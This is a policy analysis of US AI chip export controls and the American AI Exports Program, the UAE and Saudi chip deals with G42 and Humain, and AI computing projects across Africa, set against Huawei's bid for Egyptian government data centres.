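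The November 2026 rule gives Washington more ways to put pressure on other countries. BIS warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These threats concern the leakage of American computing power to China, and BIS did not extend them to countries that buy Huawei's own chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

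The United States also promotes its own technology. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, the basis for the American AI Exports Program. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the program's goals include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department runs the program and now calls it the American SI Exports Program.

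Companies form a group, or consortium, and propose a package that a foreign government could buy. The Secretary of Commerce judges the proposals in consultation with the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The first proposals had to cover the "full stack":

- chips, servers and other hardware
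- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses

American officials can then offer the chosen packages abroad from a standing "menu". The U.S. Department of Commerce says a second type of consortium forms for one specific opportunity and needs to provide only the layers that deal requires. This "on-demand" route would suit Egypt better, because its tender calls for particular data centres and Huawei has already made a detailed offer.

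A package can also be quite different from what Egypt seems to want. Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one that combines its own cloud architecture, data-management software and AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The architecture runs on US infrastructure. A ministry could use these products for office work, but they would not obviously give it its own data centre.

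### What finance is available?

Selected consortia get support from American diplomats, faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* calls the referrals "prioritized access to federal credit", which makes the financing sound a little more certain than it is. The government lender can still refuse an application that is referred to it.

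The executive order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political-risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. These come from existing agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. The program has no large fund of its own to draw on for an offer to Egypt.

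CyberScoop quotes the department as saying that financing is also "subject to applicable law", which could be a serious obstacle in Egypt. The law generally bars the Export-Import Bank from financing defence goods, although it allows some equipment used mainly for civilian purposes. Huawei's proposed data centres would serve the military and police as well as other public services. American lenders might therefore be able to support only part of a competing project, or might insist that Egypt separate the civilian systems from the rest.

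### Has the program produced any deals?

In September 2026, a claim that the program had produced no deals was very probably correct. The Commerce Department was still choosing its first packages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the executive order |
| 21 October 2025 | Commerce announces the program |
| 1 April to 30 June 2026 | Consortia submit proposals |
| 6 July 2026 | Commerce reports 78 applications |
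| 16 November 2026 | Commerce selects 33 packages |
| 30 November 2026 | Applications open for on-demand deals |

The State Department pointed to the program in August 2026 when asked about Huawei's bid, but no approved package yet existed for Egypt to consider. The on-demand route opened three months after the bid became public.

No sale through the program was publicly known by 5 December. The 33 selected packages are available to foreign customers, but a customer still has to order one. Commerce did not present the Qatar agreement as a result of the program. That agreement gives permission to export and is not a sale that the program arranged.

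Even a signed contract would not prove that the AI exports program had made a difference. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. That seems right, because Nvidia needs little diplomatic encouragement to pursue an order worth tens of billions of dollars. Federal support could matter much more for a $16 million order in a country that the large American cloud companies have neglected, especially if the customer needs a loan.

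### Should Washington sell widely or keep tight control?

David Sacks, the technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, is closely associated with the case for selling American chips widely. He argued that other countries will build AI data centres whether or not Washington approves, so refusing them American chips will lead them to buy from Huawei. On this view, early sales get engineers used to Nvidia's CUDA software and deprive Huawei of the money and users it needs to improve its products. Nvidia's chief executive also warned that too many restrictions would help Huawei, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend*.

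The Egyptian case partly supports this argument. American companies had given the country little attention, and Huawei made a detailed offer. But there is no public evidence that Washington ever refused a licence for a comparable American project in Egypt. American companies' neglect explains Huawei's opportunity better than export controls do, and looser rules alone might not have led an American company to bid.

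Supporters of tighter control reply that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia on a large scale. If all 300,000 chips in the Qatar agreement were Nvidia B300s, Huawei would need about 1.5 million of its Ascend 950DTs to match their 8-bit computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make roughly that many Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, and Chinese customers want most of them. Washington could therefore make heavy demands of a buyer like Qatar without much fear of losing the whole order.

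The reply is much less convincing for small orders like Egypt's, which Huawei can fill. Such sales would barely affect the global balance of computing power, but they could tie governments to Huawei for years. Advocates of wide sales therefore have a stronger case in countries like Egypt than in the Gulf, where orders are enormous.

The two sides also disagree about diversion, meaning the transfer of chips or computing power to users whom Washington wants to exclude. Sacks has pointed out that modern AI servers come in racks taller than a person and weighing about two tons, so inspectors can visit a data centre and count them. Counting them is a good safeguard against a large, known site secretly shipping its machines to China, but it works less well when chips pass through several small companies before anyone installs them.

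*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. If even a modest share did, the leak would be far larger than the sale Huawei is seeking in Egypt. The reports do not establish whether any chips reached China, or how many.

It is also impossible to tell from counting racks whether a Chinese company is renting them remotely, a practice the November 2026 rule now restricts. With this rule, an administration that came to office promising wider sales partly accepted the argument for controls. BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the Commerce Department may not have been its main advocate.

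Leverage is harder to assess. Supporters of export controls say Washington has the most leverage before delivery, when it can still demand security measures or limits on Chinese involvement. Supporters of sales can answer that customers will keep needing spare parts, software updates and newer chips. The Qatar agreement gives Commerce some of both kinds of leverage, since the buyer accepted conditions in advance and the authorisations run through 2028. If Qatar broke its promises, Commerce could presumably hold back later shipments, but recovering chips that had already arrived would be much harder.

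The administration has favoured exports to data centres that American companies control, which are due to receive two-thirds of Qatar's chips. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also exempts shipments to American-headquartered companies, provided the sender meets reporting rules. Morrison Foerster describes no such exemption for countries in Egypt's group. Microsoft could therefore send advanced chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without the licence it would need to send them to one in Cairo.

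## Why did the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia choose American chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted tens of thousands of the best AI chips, and only American companies could supply them. Huawei's 2025 offers in the Gulf covered small numbers of an older Ascend model. The US government granted export licences for the American chips after both countries had promised large investments in the United States and their AI companies had accepted security conditions.

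The UAE's leading AI company turned away from its Chinese suppliers in 2023 but did not get its own approval for a large Nvidia order until late 2025. In December 2026, the first buildings on its new campus were complete but not yet in service.

### G42's break with Huawei

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, so its choice of suppliers is close to being state policy. It used to work with several Chinese companies, notably on AI research, according to Fortune (2023). In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, cited the American lead in technology when explaining why G42 would drop them. The licence requirement that the US widened in October 2023 also covered the UAE, so G42 needed American approval to buy the best processors.

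Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had first removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft, it commits them to meet or exceed American standards in areas such as cybersecurity, export controls and checks on who their customers are. The Next Web reports that it also lets Microsoft audit how G42 uses the technology.

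The Biden administration then let Microsoft ship chips to its own data centres in the UAE. By late 2025 the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this is roughly 6,800 H100s, nearly seven times the computing power in Huawei's Egyptian bid. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the administration supported the Microsoft partnership while tightening chip controls.

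G42 is probably the best evidence that export licences can turn a buyer away from Huawei. But the company was also being offered $1.5 billion, and it wanted more computing power than Huawei could have supplied. The Egyptian government has no comparable offer, and its tender asks for no more computing power than Huawei could supply.

### The May 2025 agreement and the wait for licences

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42 is to build the campus, and American companies will help run it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.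 American companies would therefore operate much of the campus.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's and prevent the diversion of American technology. These promises supported an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

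The deal's best-known figure, that the UAE could import as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, never appeared in the official statements. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* traces it to press reports. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports that the arrangement would run until 2027 and might continue until 2030. The import figure is plausible for a campus of this size, since 500,000 chips at about two kilowatts each would need about a gigawatt, the whole of the first phase.

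Companies still needed export licences after the agreement, and these took longer to get. In September 2025, Microsoft received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. The actual number of chips is probably nearer 7,500, because Microsoft planned to use Nvidia's GB300, which contains the more powerful B300 processor. G42 did not receive approval until 19 November, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

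That day the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not explain the six-month wait. Microsoft's earlier licences suggest officials found it easier to approve an American operator than an Emirati one. The chips each company may buy have about a hundred times the arithmetic capacity of those in Huawei's Egyptian bid, but G42's allowance is 7% of the yearly figure reported for the UAE.

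### What changed for the UAE in July 2026

The UAE moved into Country Group A:5, the category of close partners, on 10 July 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also removed the country from Group D:4, where Egypt and Saudi Arabia remain.

Just Security's description of the change as a lifting of restrictions on chip exports to the UAE goes too far. For most A:5 countries, location alone does not trigger a licence requirement for AI chips. The July rule kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only certain buyers:

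- **UAE government agencies**, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes chip access as limited to approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* contrasts the rule with press coverage that called the hardware licence-free. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

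BIS gave partly military reasons for the rule. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

G42's exemption requires G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approved status, but the rule does not specify what would make them American. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment, and no final decision was known.

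The Next Web concludes that export control increasingly depends on who owns the company that holds the chips. That describes the pressure on G42 well, but the rule lets any commercial buyer in the UAE request approval, whether or not it is American-owned, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The UAE government's own exemption has no expiry date.

### Humain and the Saudi orders

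Saudi Arabia turned to the same suppliers later and without a break as public as G42's. Its national AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 the Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The Commerce Department gave Humain its approval in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made his first visit to the United States since 2018. A Reuters report carried by KFGO, a US radio station, valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion.

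Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, an aggregator's summary, lists Humain's plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips and enough AMD chips to draw up to a gigawatt by 2030. Elon Musk's xAI was to be the first customer of a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts. The November approval would cover about 6% of the Nvidia chips. AMD chips would presumably count towards the same limit, because the Commerce Department expressed it in Nvidia-chip equivalents.

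In September 2026, Humain and the developer DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A month later, Humain expanded its work with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

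Money could become a problem even in Saudi Arabia. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and was planning more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in the kingdom. At roughly $10 million per megawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $60 billion, excluding chips.

### Chips authorised, chips delivered and megawatts running

Announcements about the Gulf often run these figures together, although a licence does not show that a chip has arrived, and a finished building may contain no working computers. The public record in early December 2026 was as follows:

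| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips authorised | G42: up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, then licence-free purchases until April 2027. Microsoft: about 82,000 A100 equivalents | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| Chips delivered | Microsoft: 21,500 A100 equivalents by late 2025. G42: no public count | No public count |
| Megawatts running | New campus: none confirmed. Older sites: no public total for AI | No reliable public total |

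Xiao said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts online at the Abu Dhabi campus. By December, builders had finished two buildings with that capacity and the site was entering commissioning, the testing of equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the developer was also due to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

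The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department first allowed G42 to buy would use about 70 megawatts, just over a third of the first 200 megawatts in those two buildings. To fill the rest, G42 needs its later exemption or American tenants with their own permissions.

Other UAE companies are buying chips too. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a large expansion by Aleria, which is not on the July list and so would need its own licence for advanced chips. The 16,000 chips may not all count towards the UAE's total, because the expansion includes a data centre in the United States.

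### What each side gave

The investment pledges cannot be taken at face value. The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In its July 2026 rule, BIS put it at more than $1 trillion. The UAE can hardly have invested that much in three years, so BIS was probably counting pledges. The UAE's trade minister said in July that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge.

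Some of the money has gone into specific projects, such as a converted office building in Minneapolis where Core42 took 20 megawatts of data center capacity, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). The May 2025 agreement seems to require Emirati investors to match the Abu Dhabi campus's first gigawatt, which would mean financing fifty sites of that size.

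The size of a country's investment pledge did not obviously determine its chip allowance. Saudi Arabia pledged less than half as much as the UAE, yet Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received the same allowance. The UAE later got better treatment, including easier access to some military, satellite and oil-industry equipment, but by then it had also helped in a war.

Both countries gave up some control. G42 changed its equipment and accepted outside checks on its customers, and the UAE agreed to reserve its largest site for approved operators. The Commerce Department also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to Humain's approval. The department's announcement does not mention Chinese equipment, so it is unclear whether Humain had to promise anything similar to G42's promises.

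The UAE and Saudi Arabia have, in effect, let American firms supply their most advanced AI computing while Chinese firms keep other work. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023 and has supplied smart-city systems to the Saudi industrial city of Yanbu. Alibaba's cloud business operates in the kingdom through a joint venture with Saudi Telecom. In the UAE, both mobile operators bought Huawei equipment for their 5G networks. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* calls the UAE a "critical test case" for American dealings with countries that want good relations with both powers.

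### How Washington checks the buyers

BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE and says it monitors both companies' compliance. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the terms are because the Commerce Department has not published them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the mandate vague and recommends publishing the terms, which would also help other countries learn what they must do to qualify.

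At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described a monitoring system that G42 had promised to set up. American officials would use the system, known as a "common operating picture", to check that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented", according to The Next Web.

The system may have been less advanced than that sounded. In April the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said a separate secure system, G42's Regulated Technology Environment, was already operating. There is no public confirmation that American officials can now watch the clusters directly.

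No penalty against G42 or Humain over AI chips is publicly known. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), placed one of its 29 new entries under the UAE, but nothing published links that entry to AI chips. G42's exemption expires in April 2027, and this is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the threat of a fine, because BIS can let the exemption lapse without proving a violation.

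The November 2026 rule also restricts renting American computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already supplies them with large amounts must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or risk losing access to future exports. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, so a Gulf operator could legally keep some Chinese customers.

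### Have the Gulf companies really left their Chinese suppliers?

American critics doubt that a company can end years of Chinese partnerships by replacing equipment. It may keep the same staff, research contacts and customers, and Chinese firms elsewhere have used foreign subsidiaries to get restricted chips. Some critics therefore think chips sent to the Gulf could reach China. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite reports that scrapping the Biden-era caps would let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips.

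Helberg told the February hearing that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut ties with China, and that the government had carried out thorough due diligence. G42 attributes its July 2026 approval to years of engagement with several American administrations. The UAE's trade minister has dismissed the fear that chips will reach China.

These replies are reasonably convincing about Huawei equipment, which Microsoft had strong reasons to check before it invested. They are less convincing about who uses the computing power, because only the two governments and the companies can examine the monitoring that would provide the main evidence. There is no public proof that G42 has passed American chips to China. There is less evidence about Humain, because the Saudi company has published no comparable account of its links with Chinese firms.

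Democrats at the hearing questioned why Washington had approved the sales at all. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Helberg rejected the suggestion that this investment had given the UAE access to technology it could not otherwise have obtained, saying that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. There has been no finding of improper conduct.

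### Could Egypt get similar terms?

Egypt cannot make an offer on the Gulf's scale. The UAE's pledge is more than eight times Egypt's external debt. Egypt also has less electricity to spare, although its grid is larger. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the Abu Dhabi campus could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That implies the UAE's demand is around 20 gigawatts, half of Egypt's peak, for about a tenth as many people. The UAE can also afford to build new power stations for the site.

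Egypt's strategic importance gives it some bargaining power, but the United States already gets military access and cooperation from Egypt under older arrangements. The UAE had something new to offer the United States during the war with Iran.

Bargaining country by country tends to favour bigger buyers, but the small size of Egypt's order also makes its case easier. An American supplier could match the computing power in Huawei's bid with about 1% of G42's first allowance, and Egypt would not need to pledge a trillion dollars or build a gigawatt campus to justify the purchase. The July rule, which approves particular buyers instead of a whole country, is the more useful precedent. BIS could license one Egyptian ministry or data-centre operator on condition that it logs all access and checks its customers.

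The UAE's armed forces can now receive American AI chips without a licence, so military use would not automatically rule out supplying them to Egypt. But American officials might hesitate to support a system that searches a whole population's records, and Egypt is not as close a defence partner as the UAE.

A limit on Chinese equipment could also apply to a single site. Washington could require an operator such as the planned Africa Data Centres Egypt to keep Huawei hardware away from its American chips without asking Egypt to close Huawei's cloud region in Cairo. Saudi Arabia already has both American chip orders and Chinese cloud services.

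Egyptian companies might also rent computing power from the Gulf. The American and Emirati governments designed the Abu Dhabi campus to serve users within 3,200 kilometres, and Cairo is about 2,400 kilometres away. Renting there could suit a start-up whose data may legally leave Egypt, but probably not a police database. Iran has also threatened the site, so an Egyptian customer would risk losing service in a war.

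Microsoft's role would be harder to reproduce in Egypt. The company expected to invest more than $4.6 billion in data centres and related equipment in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2025, and its assurance agreement gave American officials a partner they already trusted. Microsoft and G42 have since tried to extend their partnership to Kenya, but no large American company has publicly offered the Egyptian government a similar arrangement.

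## Who is building AI computing elsewhere in Africa?

The best-documented AI cluster in Africa outside Egypt is a private one in Cape Town with almost 2,000 Nvidia chips. A far larger project in Kenya, announced with the support of the US government, has stalled over money and electricity. Huawei has no publicly known Ascend cluster in Africa, but it built many of the continent's mobile networks and several government data centres, often with Chinese loans.

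### Kenya's billion-dollar data centre

Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment package for Kenya in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi. It would run entirely on geothermal power, which comes from underground heat and is available day and night. The centre would offer Microsoft's Azure cloud services to East Africa.

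The commitment was looser than the headlines suggested. According to G42, the two companies and Kenya's technology ministry were to sign a letter of intent, which the American and Emirati governments had helped to draft. G42 would lead the effort to arrange the $1 billion, which also had to cover language models, training and internet connections. The cloud service would open within 24 months after the parties signed "definitive agreements", but there is no public sign that they have done so.

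In May 2026, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that the project was unlikely to go ahead. Ruto had just told local leaders that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. He had made a similar point to Kenyans in Qatar six months earlier. According to Kimani's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (2026), he also told them that Kenya was already cutting power to some customers between 5 pm and 10 pm each day.

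Ruto was describing the largest version of the project. The first phase was to be around 100 megawatts, with up to a gigawatt later, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. A hundred megawatts is about 3% of Kenya's capacity, which would strain a grid with evening power cuts but would not require shutting down half the country. $1 billion could build about that much, not counting chips. A gigawatt would have cost at least $10 billion.

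The more immediate obstacle was probably a dispute over who would bear the commercial risk. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it could not promise as much as Microsoft asked. Business Daily's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* adds that Microsoft also wanted Kenya to recruit neighbouring countries as customers and guarantee network connections across the region. John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's technology ministry, replied that cloud customers pay for what they use and that Kenya could not make promises for other governments.

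Both positions are understandable, since Microsoft would have been building for a market that might not appear, and Kenya would have had to pay for computers that might sit idle. Semafor reported that the National Treasury had already declined to approve funding for the project. Emphasizing electricity also helped Ruto politically, because he was trying to raise $38 billion for power plants and other infrastructure, partly by selling state assets.

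The project has not clearly been cancelled. Tanui said in May that talks were continuing, and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, denied that the government had suspended it. But no new size or opening date has followed, and in September *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it the company's most stalled African project. A month later, Microsoft reportedly told staff at its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi that it was closing the centre's engineering operations (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). The 2024 package had relied on developers from that centre, which then had 500 employees, to mentor local start-ups.

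The US government gave mostly diplomatic help. It brought the parties together and helped with the letter, but there is no public evidence that it offered to finance power plants or guarantee Microsoft's income, and without either, its support did little for the project. Export controls seem to have mattered less. Khusoko, a small Kenyan business site, claims that concern about G42's links with China delayed clearance for the chips, but the fuller accounts of the breakdown do not mention this.

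Other companies have asked less of the Kenyan state. Oracle plans a cloud region in Nairobi inside a data centre run by a local firm, iXAfrica, and was moving closer to launching it in November, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. Tanui said the government had needed to provide only power, connectivity and security for projects such as Oracle's. Amaco, a Greek company, has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the grid at all (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). A cluster the size of Huawei's Egyptian bid would need three to four megawatts before cooling, which Kenya's existing supply could easily provide.

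### Cassava's chips in Cape Town

Cassava, the company behind the AI part of Egypt's planned Nvidia-based data centre, started in South Africa. Its public statements ran well ahead of its hardware:

| Date | What Cassava announced or had running |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Plans for 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa by June 2025 |
| November 2025 | A purchase of 12,000 GPUs for five sites, with some being installed near Cape Town |
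| May 2026 | Cape Town about to go live; a 20-megawatt site planned in Johannesburg |
| June 2026 | Cape Town running, with almost 2,000 GPUs |
| November 2026 | Cape Town reportedly full; up to $1 billion sought for more chips |

The original plan was to spend up to $720 million, according to TechCentral. In November 2025, Cassava's founder, Strive Masiyiwa, told a conference that the 12,000 chips were "already here" (ITWeb, 2025). He can hardly have meant all of them, because six months later a Cassava executive told ITWeb that having 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across Africa was an "aspiration". Masiyiwa also said Nvidia had told him there were only 80 of its GPUs on the whole continent. That is hard to believe as a literal count, since American cloud companies already had data centres in South Africa.

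The best evidence of working hardware comes from TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its June list put the Cape Town system in 36th place. The entry gives no GPU count, but the number can be worked out from the 285,696 "cores" it lists. The servers are a Hewlett Packard Enterprise model with eight Nvidia H200s, which have 132 cores each by this way of counting, and two ordinary processors with 48 cores each:

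- (8 × 132) + (2 × 48) = 1,152 cores per server
- 285,696 ÷ 1,152 = 248 servers
- 248 × 8 = 1,984 GPUs

That matches the 2,000 GPUs Cassava now claims, which is two-thirds of the number promised for South Africa and a sixth of the total planned for the continent. The South African rollout is about a year late.

The Cape Town cluster is still large by African standards. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more and faster memory. The cluster therefore has about twice the arithmetic capacity of the 2,008 chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid, and roughly a fifth more memory bandwidth. The ranking is based on a test of 64-bit scientific calculation, so it shows that the chips work together but is a poor guide to how well they run AI models.

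Few of Cassava's customers are public. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) said that several organisations it funds, working in eight African countries, would get access to Cassava's computing power. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Cape Town site is running at full capacity. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot tell whether the business makes money without knowing who rents the chips, for how long and at what price. In October 2026 Cassava also began offering Nvidia's Nemotron models as a service (Cassava Technologies, *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*), so some customers may come to depend on Nvidia for models as well as chips.

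Cassava's growth will need a lot of money and power. At $40,000 per B300, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, with nothing left for servers or networks. Its fundraising talks with investors in the Middle East and the United States may not succeed. A Cassava executive said that 40,000 GPUs would require more than 100 megawatts, or at least 2.5 kilowatts each (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). At that rate, the Johannesburg site's 20 megawatts would support up to 8,000 GPUs.

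Cassava had two advantages over the Kenyan project. It started small, in a data centre it already owned, and it did not need a government to promise to buy anything. The US government's International Development Finance Corporation also agreed to lend up to $300 million to the group's data centre business, then invested in Cassava alongside Google in 2024. This funding came before the American AI Exports Program and attracted much less attention than Ruto's state visit, but it helped a company that now has Nvidia chips running.

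### Smaller and less certain projects

South Africa has attracted most of the other documented projects. In August 2026 the cloud provider Stratos Lab and two partners announced a system with more than 400 Nvidia B300s (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). If they install it, this little-known company will have at least as much arithmetic capacity as Huawei offered the Egyptian state. The advertised total of 7.2 exaflops (7,200 petaflops) is somewhat high because it assumes 18 petaflops per chip, a speed the B300 reaches only with a technique that skips some of the calculations. By the usual measure, the total would be about 5.4 exaflops.

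The University of Cape Town says it is setting up a GPU cluster for African researchers under a programme funded by Britain and Canada (*UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). Microsoft is spending another $329 million on its cloud business in South Africa, where it already has data centres and customers.

Plans elsewhere are vaguer. MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, and a UAE-based investor intend to build "AI-ready" data centres in South Africa and Nigeria. The term usually means that a building has enough power and cooling for AI chips, without specifying whose chips it will use. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* lists Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco among the company's next locations, but Cassava has not shown that any facilities are running there.

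According to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, and control of electricity, minerals and regulation matters more to the continent's AI development than computing power itself. The Kenyan case supports the point about electricity, but the Cape Town case suggests that a company can find a few megawatts where it already has a suitable building.

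### What Huawei already has in Africa

Huawei has sold telecoms equipment in Africa since the late 1990s. According to a widely repeated estimate from around 2019, it supplied about 70% of the continent's 4G networks. The estimate's origin is hard to trace, but nobody seriously disputes that Huawei is the leading supplier. It typically sells equipment to mobile operators, then maintains it and trains their engineers.

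Huawei has since moved into computing. It opened a cloud region in Johannesburg in 2019, five years before the one in Cairo, and has equipped data centres for several governments. In Kenya, it won a contract in 2019, worth about $170 million, for a national data centre and "smart city" systems at Konza, a planned technology city. In Senegal, it supplied a national data centre that opened in 2021, and the president ordered officials to move all government data there. These centres mainly provide storage and ordinary computing. They give Huawei customers and local staff, but there is no public evidence that they contain Ascend clusters.

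Chinese state banks made many of these sales possible. In a typical arrangement, the Export-Import Bank of China lends to an African government and pays the Chinese contractor directly. The government then repays the bank, often at about 2% interest over as long as 20 years. In 2004, the China Development Bank also set up a $10 billion credit line for Huawei and its customers, which later grew to $30 billion. A finance ministry that could not borrow cheaply elsewhere might reasonably choose Huawei even if a European competitor had better equipment.

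This kind of credit is less suited to AI chips. A telecoms tower or fibre cable can last for decades, but an AI chip may be uneconomic after about five years. A government that bought chips with a 20-year loan would still be repaying it after three more generations of hardware. Chinese lenders have also become more cautious. Researchers at Boston University found that Chinese loans to African governments fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023. A bank could still easily finance a few thousand chips, preferably with a shorter loan.

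### Does a small first sale lead to lasting dominance?

American analysts often cite telecoms as evidence that a first sale by Huawei, won with a low price and a loan, leads to years of further orders. If the same happened with AI, a sale of 2,008 chips to Egypt could matter far more than an order that small normally would.

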